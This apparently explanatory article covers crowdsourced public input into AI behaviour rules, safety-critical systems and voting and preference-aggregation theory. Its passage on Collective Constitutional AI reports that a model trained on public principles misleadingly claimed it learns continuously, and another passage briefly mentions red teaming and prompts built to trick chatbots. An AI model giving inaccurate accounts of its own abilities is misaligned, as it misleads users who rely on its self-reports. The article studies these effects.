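# Crowdsourcing public input on AI design and its limits for safety-critical systems

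## What crowdsourcing and safety-critical mean

Crowdsourcing means giving a task to a large group of people through an open or broad call, instead of to chosen staff or experts. Firms have used it to get T-shirt designs and answers to research problems, and governments have used it to recruit volunteers for science. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to learn how people want a system to behave, to have outsiders compare its answers, and to get them to look for its faults. A safety-critical system is one whose failure could cause death, serious injury or large-scale damage, such as the flight controls of an airliner. AI systems can be safety-critical when they drive cars, advise doctors or operate computer networks. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) makes the usual argument for asking the public about AI, which is that developers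 of a technology with such far-reaching effects should consult the people it will affect. How far this argument applies to safety-critical systems depends on what developers ask the public to do.

### Crowdsourcing and its neighbours

The journalist Jeff Howe introduced the word "crowdsourcing" in *Wired* magazine in 2006 to describe a company taking work its employees used to do and offering it, by open call, to a large and undefined network of people. The word spread quickly and was used loosely. In *Towards an integrating crowdsourcing definition*, Estellés Arolas and González Ladrón-de-Guevara (2012) collected 36 definitions from the research literature and found that scholars disagreed even on whether Wikipedia counts. The two researchers extracted eight features: a definable crowd, a task with a clear goal, some reward for the crowd, an identifiable initiator, a benefit to that initiator,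 a participatory online process, an open call, and the internet as the medium. Wikipedia lacks three of them because nobody in particular sets the task, collects the benefit or issues the call. YouTube lacks more because people who upload videos are using a free service and have no set task.

Like a YouTube user, a person who chats with a language model is using a service, so by this test the conversation is not crowdsourcing, even if the company later trains a model on it. If the company asks the same person to choose the better of two answers, it has set a task, and this comes much closer to crowdsourcing.

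Crowdsourcing calls vary in how open they are. Estellés Arolas and González Ladrón-de-Guevara accept three forms: a call that anybody may answer, one addressed to a community with particular knowledge, and one that goes out to everybody but with control over who gets in. They note that Boeing sought help designing its 787 airliner from about 100 of its suppliers, not the general public. The U.S. Code (2016) definition is looser still, referring only to soliciting voluntary contributions from a group of individuals or organisations, especially an online community. In every case, people choose to come forward. IEEE's *Crowdsourcing*, an entry by the engineers' professional association, describes the pool of contributors as open and self-selecting.

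Crowdsourcing differs from a random-sample survey in that participants select themselves. In a random-sample survey, the researcher draws names from a list of the population, so that each person has a known chance of selection, and then seeks answers from those people. Some of them refuse, but nobody outside the sample can volunteer. The survey gives an estimate of what the whole population thinks, with a margin of error, which an open call does not provide however many people reply.

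The organisers of a citizens' panel also choose members by lottery (sortition), usually with quotas for age, sex, region and similar traits, so that a small group resembles the population. The members hear evidence and debate it before they answer, whereas a survey records the opinions people already hold. In a stakeholder consultation, a public body or company puts a proposal to parties with a known interest in it, such as manufacturers, trade unions or patients' groups, and each responds on behalf of that interest. Expert review depends least on the number of participants, because the organiser picks a few people for their competence and relies on the quality of their reasons.

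Real projects mix these forms. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project to bring public input into technology. In 2023, it worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, on a set of principles for a model. The organisation's *Alignment Assemblies* describes those principles as "co-written by a thousand representative Americans", which suggests both a crowd ("a thousand") and a sample ("representative").

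Public input is the wider term. It covers all views, ratings, reports and tests from people outside the developing organisation, however they came to take part. It therefore includes the views of a panel chosen by lottery, which is not crowdsourcing, but excludes a contest among a company's own employees, even though such a contest can be crowdsourcing.

### Four tasks for a crowd

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to answer the way the developer wants, tests it, releases it and monitors its performance in use. Outsiders can contribute at nearly every stage, but they do different work at each.

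*Stating values* means saying what a system ought to do or what risks it ought not to run. It belongs before the developer has fixed the rules for the model's behaviour, and again when the developer decides what to test for and what result would stop a release. In its pilot with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project asked which principles the public wants an AI to follow. In its pilot with OpenAI, it asked which risks and harms of language models the US public wants measured and reduced, and the organisers meant the resulting ranked list to inform tests and release criteria.

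*Rating outputs* is a narrower task, in which participants score a model's actual answers or pick the best one. Developers use the results mainly in the later stages of training, and sometimes to compare finished models.

*Finding faults* puts the participant in the role of an adversary. Red teaming is an attempt to make a system fail to find its faults. It can happen before release, while the developer can still hold the model back, or after. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of faults, usually in a system already in use. In both cases, developers use the faults people find to make repairs and plan the next round of tests.

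*Reporting incidents* requires no search for failures. A user, patient or bystander encounters a harmful failure in ordinary use and tells the developer or a public body. These reports come only after release, and sometimes only after somebody has been hurt, but they reflect real conditions of use, which testers can only guess at.

### How ratings and documents shape a model

Preference data are people's rankings or ratings of model answers that a developer uses to train or adjust a model. In the common method, raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a separate scoring model on many such choices until it gives higher scores to the answers people picked. The language model then writes new answers, the scoring model grades them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters' choices therefore also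 influence how the model answers requests they never saw. A behaviour document is a developer's written rules for its model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The latter mostly explains principles, but Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that it also has hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to construct training material, including conversations where the document is relevant, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers.

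Those rankings have the same form as preference data, but a model makes the judgments, guided by the document. Outsiders' influence therefore shifts from individual ratings to the document's wording. A rater affects one comparison among a great many, while somebody who gets a sentence into a behaviour document may affect all the training material that the model builds from it. Neither effect is certain. Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals, so a rule in the document describes what the developer is aiming for, and somebody still has to test whether the model complies.

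### Safety-critical systems

In *Safety Critical Systems*, a short 2002 survey of the field, the computer scientist John Knight defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could lead to consequences "determined to be unacceptable". The traditional cases are medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Knight adds emergency telephone lines, electricity and water, because a long outage of any of these will also injure or kill people. IEEE's *Safety Critical* explains that the label brings special requirements for how engineers develop and verify a system, and for the evidence of reliability they must produce before anyone uses it.

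Automated driving is the plainest AI example. Software steers, brakes and accelerates a car in traffic, and a misjudgement can kill within seconds.

Clinical decision support software uses a patient's data to suggest a diagnosis or dose, or to warn of a dangerous drug combination. It is a less obvious case because a clinician makes the decision, but Knight's discussion of engineering software suggests that it is safety-critical to the extent that clinicians rely on it. He counts a structural analysis program as safety-critical, though it builds nothing, because engineers assume its results are correct and an error could lead to a defective bridge.

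The third example is an AI agent with access to real infrastructure. An agent is a model that can act through software tools, such as by running commands or changing settings, as well as produce text. If an agent is connected to the controls of a water network or a hospital's computers, its mistakes have real-world effects. Ordinary software already carries this danger. On 26 October 1992, the London ambulance service moved the whole city at once from manual to computer dispatch. The new system broke down as demand rose during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think the delays led to deaths or injuries.

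Whether a language model is safety-critical thus depends on how it is used. The same model may write birthday verses for one customer and recommend insulin doses for another, and only the second use is safety-critical.

Civil aviation gives an idea of the reliability that such a label can bring with it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. In its guidance to manufacturers, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the limits are roughly these:

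| Class of failure | Typical effect | Upper limit, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

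A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The figure applies to each separate way in which the aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically, and its history explains why. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, preparing to certify Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in the design of systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all such faults together. To make the sum usable it then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided:

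10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA does not rely on the number alone. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, and a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The number is also not a forecast or a goal for the accident rate. Other fields set other targets, in other units. Knight cites the system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which was required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. But targets near the aviation end of the range are so strict that testing alone cannot confirm them.

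### Value questions and factual questions

Whether a system is safe enough depends on which risks and trade-offs are acceptable, which is partly a matter of values, and on whether the system meets a given requirement, which is a matter of fact. The Concorde calculation involved both. The estimate that severe accidents happened about once in a million hours was factual and could have been wrong. Allowing a new aircraft to impose about the same risk was a judgement about what passengers and people on the ground should have to bear, and more accident data could not have settled it.

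In automated driving, a single software setting can raise both a factual question and a value judgment. Suppose a car estimates the probability that a person is in its path and brakes hard when the estimate passes some threshold. With a low threshold, the car will make more needless emergency stops and will sometimes be hit by the vehicle behind, while with a high threshold it will brake too late for more pedestrians. Engineers have to find out how many accidents of each kind result from a given threshold, at dusk or in rain. Deciding which combination to accept means weighing the safety of passengers, who chose to ride in the car, against that of pedestrians, who did not. Engineers' training gives them no special authority on that decision, and the people who walk on those streets have an obvious claim to a say in it.

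Suppose that a regulator, after hearing them, sets a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. If a poll then finds that nine in ten people believe the car meets that limit, the result measures public confidence, not how often the car misses pedestrians.

The two questions overlap somewhat. People cannot weigh a trade-off sensibly without some idea of what they would give up under each option, which is one reason organisers of citizens' panels brief the members first. Answering the factual question also takes judgement, because somebody must decide how much evidence is enough and which streets are typical. The FAA itself relies heavily on engineering judgement. Still, the two questions call for different kinds of reason. An objection that a threshold is unfair to pedestrians has to be answered with an argument about fairness, while a doubt about whether the car meets the limit can only be answered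 with evidence about the car. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project divided the work along similar lines. Andresen reports that Siddarth thought it pointless to ask the public to design evaluations for models, and that Huang wanted the public's worries to count while leaving it to experts to say what can plausibly be evaluated.

One of the crowd's four tasks, stating values, concerns what is acceptable. Two others, finding faults and reporting incidents, concern facts about how a system behaves. A single confirmed failure, whoever reports it, can refute the claim that a system never does a certain thing. The fourth task, rating outputs, involves both values and facts. A rater who prefers one of two answers about a drug dose may think it is correct or may just like its tone, and the preference data record only the choice, not the reason.

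## Asking the public how an AI system should behave

Developers have tried three ways of asking the public what an AI system should do. People write short rules and vote on one another's, or they rank a model's answers to sample requests and explain the ranking, or they talk at length to an interviewer, now often a language model. In every case the organisers have to turn the replies into something that can change a model, and much of the outcome depends on how they do that.

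### Writing statements and voting on them

Polis is an open-source platform on which people write statements and vote on them. The organisers start with a question and a few seed statements that show participants what a useful contribution looks like. Each participant votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on a series of statements and can add new ones for later participants to vote on. Participants cannot reply to one another. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, using principal components analysis to find the directions along which votes differ most. It then divides the map into clusters, called opinion groups.

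The organisers also need a rule for picking statements. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used a measure called group-aware consensus. They estimated the share of each opinion group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the shares together. With two groups, A and B:

consensus = (share of A that agrees) × (share of B that agrees)

The result is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if at least one group contains nobody who does. Suppose that 100 people, 80 in group A and 20 in group B, vote on two invented statements:

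| Statement | Group A (80 people) | Group B (20 people) | Total agreeing | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Obey the user" | 80 agree (100%) | 8 agree (40%) | 88 | 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40 |
| "Keep answers short" | 68 agree (85%) | 18 agree (90%) | 86 | 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77 |

"Obey the user" wins by two votes on a simple count. Group-aware consensus puts it far behind because most of group B does not want it, and support from group A cannot make up for that.

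*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a process like this is still a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everybody. The formula answers part of the objection, since it lets a small opinion group block a rule, but it protects only the groups that the clustering happens to find. The 14 people who did not agree with "Keep answers short" could all be blind users who need fuller descriptions, and the score would be the same. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups but 0.59 if there are five. Like any rule for combining votes, the formula is also open to paradoxes.

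### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis for their 2023 set of principles, which they called a constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's training method as a promising starting point because it steers a model through written principles, which members of the public can supply.

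A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains that unscreened participants in the pilots were confused and sent in off-topic text. The screening produced cleaner data but made the sample less representative.

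Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. Between them they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which works out at about 38 each. (The organisers give an average of 34 per person, but that looks like the number of votes per statement.)

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by criteria it had fixed beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. The method could not accommodate two proposals for preventing harm, one that the AI should report illegal activity and another that people with a criminal record should not have access to it. The moderators removed both. They reasoned that a constitution only guides a model's choice between possible answers, so it cannot give the model a way to report a crime or stop somebody from opening an account.

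The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then kept the public statements with the highest group-aware consensus until those also contained 95 ideas. They matched the size because they knew their training method worked with a text of that length. The cut-off score was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both opinion groups needs about 85% support in each to reach it. More than half of the statements scored below the cut-off.

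Next, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging removed some of the emphasis that repetition had given to certain ideas. Ten statements about objectivity and bias became four principles. Anthropic conceded that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and was unsure whether it had made the right choice. The finished public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own.

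About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. It left out some of the sharpest disagreements. One statement said the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another said it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to be included, so the constitution gives the model no guidance from the public on which should come first.

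Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. For each, a grader model guided by that constitution supplied the preference data. The public model correctly answered 72.3% of general-knowledge questions and 85.6% of school mathematics questions, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large difference for disability. Anthropic calls the overall difference in bias clear but small. Because there was only one model per constitution, nobody knows how much of that difference a second training run would reproduce.

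Human raters also chatted with two models at a time and chose the better reply. The researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The models were about equally helpful. The standard model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, which equates to winning about 53 comparisons in 100, and Huang and colleagues describe the gap as only just statistically significant. However, their labels conflict, because the table of scores calls this measure "harmfulness", which would reverse the meaning. Anthropic's 2023 account reports no significant difference. This evidence doesn't clearly show that the public's principles made the model safer or more dangerous to talk to.

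These tests leave out most of what would matter in safety-critical use. The researchers did not report how often either model gave wrong medical advice, helped with a weapon or a computer intrusion, or caused damage when controlling software tools. The lack of a medical test matters because the standard constitution has a principle against giving an impression of medical authority and the public one has no close match. The organisers had included a similar rule among the seed statements.

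The researchers also did not directly measure whether the models followed their principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, still described that question as uninvestigated. Individual answers suggest that the principles had some effect, though not always a welcome one. The public constitution favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model replied that its initial training had fixed its knowledge, which is closer to the truth. Training on this harmless-sounding principle had apparently rewarded a misleading answer, even though the public constitution also demands honesty.

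Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address conflicts between principles. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the response that least encourages people to hurt themselves or others, and another is to choose the one most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter". Participants voted on such statements separately, and the researchers left the model to resolve the conflict.

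Choices outside the constitution also mattered. Anthropic used the same set of training requests for both models and later called this "likely a mistake", since some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those requests. An early model answered "hey" by apologizing for its inappropriate and harmful previous responses. The researchers fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data, a change that clearly affected safety but that no participant had voted on.

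Anthropic added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this research for the addition.

### Ranking a model's answers

OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than write rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published in February, mentioned that around 1,000 people had been reviewing model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies. The full study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), followed in August. It had about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could write their reasons in their own language.

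The participants saw between 5 and 20 requests that the researchers had picked because people might reasonably differ about the best response. One, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Each request came with four possible answers. The researchers had generated three to cover a range of opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored a set of ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own. They never had to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour document.

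OpenAI compared these preferences with the Model Spec using a "Model Spec Ranker", a language model instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

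If OpenAI counted the 80% agreement over pairs of answers, a ranker that guessed at random would already score 50%. OpenAI also notes that the model it used as the ranker had previously been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the document. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like, rather than because their preferences matched the Model Spec. The Model Spec is vague enough to allow this. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different readers could rank answers quite differently under that rule.

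The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the material and drafted the amendments, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the system to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read everything if there were many more participants.

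OpenAI's internal reviewers then had the final say on the proposals. The company adopted some, deferred others to later work, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also said that public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Model Spec, especially platform-level rules, which customers and users cannot override.

OpenAI was cautious because participants judged each case on its own, without weighing one principle against another, which is also the study's main limitation. They could, for example, approve of an erotic story without considering children's safety or the risk that some users would come to rely on the model emotionally. The reviewers did consider such risks, including whether a permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. That was reasonable, but participants might have weighed these risks too if asked, and their rankings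 do not show how. OpenAI also did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and it concedes that its interpretation may not perfectly match what they meant.

The company also acknowledges that few people took part compared with the world's population, that the choice of requests shaped the feedback, and that the sample answers predated some of its newer safety training. It worried about the legitimacy of a process with so many automated parts, which people may find hard to interpret. In a later description of its approach, OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment as one of its channels for public feedback.

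### Interviews conducted by an AI

A ranking takes a minute or two and leaves little room for unexpected answers. An interviewer can ask what someone means, but paying people to interview thousands of others is slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews, and tested it on 1,250 professionals. According to Dataconomy (2025), Claude drafts questions to suit the research goals, and researchers revise them. It then interviews each participant in writing, adapting its questions to the replies. Finally, it groups the transcripts by theme, while researchers supply context and judgement.

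In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part in interviews over a single week, and 80,508 people from 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone the same core questions and followed up on their answers. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, the question about hopes was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" A later question asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Claude assigned each person's hopes to one category and their worries to as many as applied.

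The largest group, 19%, most wanted AI to help them do better work. The most common worry was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). About 12% thought AI was too restricted and 11% thought it was too agreeable, so a developer could not have satisfied everyone by changing its rules in one direction. Just under 7% raised existential risk.

The interviews also recorded experiences that voting on rules would miss. In a separate analysis, 37% of people described unreliable answers as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of those had encountered the problem themselves. People in law, finance, government and healthcare raised the subject at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable answers first-hand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decision-making. These are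 users' own unchecked accounts and can't establish an error rate, but developers could use them to decide where to measure one.

Anthropic writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude and that they reinforced the importance of work already under way. On a later page about the tool, it writes that the insights ["help shape how we build Claude"]. Neither account includes an example of a principle, training method or product decision that changed as a result. The next steps announced in the March report are further research, starting with a study of Claude's effect on users' wellbeing, and continued work with scientists and charities.

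Anthropic had already replaced the constitution when the interview results appeared. Fortune (2026) covered the new document two months earlier, in January. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it. Published sources therefore link one added principle to the experiment with 1,002 people, but they don't link any specific change to the interviews with 80,508 people.

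The company has since sought views from the general public, not only its own users. For the Anthropic Public Record, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. The questions concerned hopes, fears and government policy, not how a model should answer. When asked to pick the measures most likely to make AI benefit humanity, 47% chose legal liability for AI companies and 44% chose putting safety before growth. A company can act on such answers but cannot copy them directly into a document that sets out how a model should behave. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly and extend it beyond the United States.

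### Do people have settled preferences to report?

All three methods work best when people already have views about AI behaviour and only need a chance to express them, but there is good reason to doubt that people always have such views.

The two Anthropic studies from late 2025 show how much the form of a question can affect what a developer learns about public concern over job loss. In the interviews, 22% of people raised jobs and the economy as a worry, while 64% of survey respondents were worried about job loss. The interviews reached people who already used Claude and the survey reached the general public, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. In the survey, 54% of Americans who use AI at work every day were worried, compared with about 25% of all North American interviewees. Much of the remaining gap seems likely to come from the format, and neither number is wrong. Interviewees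 had to think of the subject themselves, while survey respondents saw it on a list of 20 possible harms and were counted if they were at least "somewhat worried".

Question order and follow-up questions also affect people's answers. Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes before worries may have led people to dwell on the positive. It also found that many who began by talking about productivity changed the subject when the interviewer asked what they hoped to gain from it. Someone who wanted to automate email, for example, then said they wanted more time with family. The interviewer may have uncovered a deeper preference or prompted a new one, and the transcript alone cannot show which.

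Researchers who select the cases in advance also limit what people can say about them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons people gave for preferring one model answer to another with the values that other people stated before using any model in the study. The reasons were mostly about direct, correct and helpful answers, while tone, fairness and safety came up far more often in the stated values. The paper's explanation is that dangerous situations seldom arise in ordinary use, and that people have no occasion to mention a point on which a model already behaves well. This is a serious defect for a safety-critical system, because the rare cases are the ones in which people die. Organisers can include such cases deliberately, but they have to think of them first.

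A ranking also doesn't explain why someone preferred one answer to another. In one of their examples, a user writes that he has "a flurk in my glooben", and two answers both politely ask what he means. The person who ranked them preferred the longer, more specific answer because the other seemed a little snarky, but the ranking alone could suggest a rule in favour of detail. Bell and colleagues built one constitution from written reasons and stated values, and compared it with one inferred from rankings alone. Survey participants strongly preferred the one based on reasons and values, although models trained on the two scored about the same on standard tests. This supports OpenAI's decision to collect explanations along with rankings.

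Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* that surveys and crowdsourcing detach preferences from the situations in which people make real decisions. They also criticise asking once and treating the answer as fixed. People's answers can shift because of measurement error from fatigue, wording or question order, but also because they have learned something. People who judge a series of model answers often revise their criteria along the way, which researchers call criteria drift, so they may judge the twentieth answer by a different standard from the first.

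Participants in the Polis exercise largely agreed with one another, but most of the statements they voted on were general. The typical statement had a gap of about 75 percentage points between the share of votes that agreed and the share that disagreed. A defender of these methods could cite that gap as evidence that people were not making up their minds on the spot. However, Zent and colleagues note that aims such as "helpful, honest, and harmless" avoid objection because they are abstract, and Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle and disagree on how to apply it. OpenAI's participants considered concrete cases, and they disagreed with the Model Spec where honesty or fairness alone does not determine what a model should write.

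The answers are still useful. People form many of their opinions when they are first asked, and a view reached after thinking about a case deserves more respect than a reflex. But organisers should find out how much a result depends on how they ask the question. In the case of the car that brakes when it estimates that a pedestrian may be in its path, one group of participants could hear how many pedestrians each setting would injure, another could hear how many rear-end collisions it would cause, and a third could hear both figures and have time to discuss them. If all three groups chose roughly the same setting, the engineers could use the result. If their choices differed widely, the organisers would have learned mainly how their questions affect the answers, and they would need to go back to the participants with the full trade-off before anyone wrote a number into the software.

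## Combining many answers into one rule

People who have thought a trade-off through will still disagree. An aggregation rule turns their answers into one result, and different rules can produce different results from the same answers. In the invented Polis vote, "Obey the user" won on a simple count but lost on group-aware consensus. Choosing a rule is a value judgement about whose objections count and how much, and organisers usually make it before anyone else takes part.

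### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must decide how a medical chatbot should respond to a question about a dangerous dose of a drug. It could answer in full, answer with a warning, or refuse. Cal dislikes warnings because he thinks they give people false confidence.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Full answer | Warning | Refusal |
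| Ben | Warning | Refusal | Full answer |
| Cal | Refusal | Full answer | Warning |

Ann and Cal prefer a full answer to a warning, Ann and Ben prefer a warning to a refusal, and Ben and Cal prefer a refusal to a full answer. Every option loses to another by two votes to one. If a chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, whichever option the chair held back will win.

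In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of rankings that people might hold.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts them in that order.
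- The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two, whatever they think of a third.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Designers therefore have to give something up. With majority voting on pairs, they lose the guarantee of a ranking without cycles. With the Borda count, in which each voter gives no points to their last choice, one to the next and so on up, they lose the third condition. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with five options. Half the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w and the other half y, w, x, u, v. Counting one voter from each half, x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If the organisers drop u and v, which nobody ranked first, y wins by 3 points to 2. The organisers can therefore change the winner by changing the list of options, even if every voter's preferences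 stay the same.

Majority voting produces no cycle if the options lie along a scale and everybody likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats or ties with every other setting. Preferences about the threshold at which a car brakes for a possible pedestrian may well fit this pattern. Organisers can also avoid Arrow's theorem by collecting scores instead of rankings, but then they have to assume that one person's 5 means the same as another's.

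### How preference training combines raters

Developers who train a model on people's choices between answers are also using an aggregation rule, even if they never chose one. The usual method gives each answer a single score and assumes that

chance of picking A over B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Training then looks for the scores that best fit all the choices. Because the scoring model has no information about who made each choice, it cannot distinguish two groups with opposite views from one group that chooses inconsistently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It can be the rater's identity or the standard the rater applied, as when a developer mixes choices about helpfulness with choices about harmlessness.

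They proved that with hidden context, this training ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, which differs from the points version only in scale. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen evenly at random, and a scoring model that can give any answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the theorem describes an idealised version of it.

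A Borda count is often harmless. It ranks answers by their average benefit if the hidden differences amount to the same random noise on every answer. It goes wrong when some answers matter far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises mostly well-off school students on college admissions. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

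The loss is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a change benefits 60 people by 1 unit each and costs 40 people 5 units each:

60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140

If each person picks what is better for them, the change wins 60 comparisons in 100. The scoring model therefore scores the change about 0.41 higher than leaving things alone, since ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The score would be the same if the 40 people lost 500 units each. More data of the same kind would not help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using only comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit.

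If raters judged only by their own needs, a drug interaction warning that applies to one patient in fifty could disappear from a medical chatbot's answers in the same way. Asking people how strongly they feel would supply the missing information, but the same researchers caution that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters also already have an incentive to misreport their preferences under a Borda count.

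### Five rules for the same hundred people

Organisers who know about the 60 small gains and the 40 larger losses still have to decide what to do about them.

| Rule | Result for the change | What organisers need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accept, 60 to 40 | One vote each | Ignores the size of gains and losses |
| Average | Reject, at −1.4 per person | Gains and losses on a common scale | Many small gains can outweigh one disaster |
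| Support across opinion groups | Reject if the 40 form their own group (1.00 × 0 = 0) | Votes and a way of finding groups | Little protection for losers scattered among the groups |
| Protected minimum | Reject if nobody may lose more than, say, 2 units | An agreed limit on losses | Somebody has to set the limit |
| Disagreement kept as data | No decision yet | A record of how answers vary | Somebody still has to decide |

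Most of these rules reject this change, but they give different results when the harm falls on very few people. Suppose 99 people gain 1 unit each and one person loses 50. The majority approves, and the net gain is 49. Support across groups is also high, because even in an opinion group of 20, the loser is only one member. Only the protected minimum is sure to stop the change. This pattern is common in safety-critical systems, where the benefit is often a little convenience for many people and the harm is a death.

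A protected minimum has to limit risk rather than forbid fatal outcomes, since forbidding them would rule out road traffic altogether. It could, for instance, state the highest chance of injury that a car may impose on any class of road user. How high that chance should be is another value question, and a majority of drivers might favor a high limit that benefits them but puts cyclists at greater risk.

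Developers can preserve disagreement among raters by training the scoring model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. A wide range shows that raters disagreed or judged by different standards. Developers can examine those answers, or favour answers whose score is acceptable even at the low end of the range. The second approach is close to a protected minimum, and the researchers tried it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Distributional preference learning still depends on what the organisers collected. From comparisons alone, developers would learn that 40 of the 100 people opposed the change, but not that they stood to lose five times as much as the others gained.

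### Juries of scoring models

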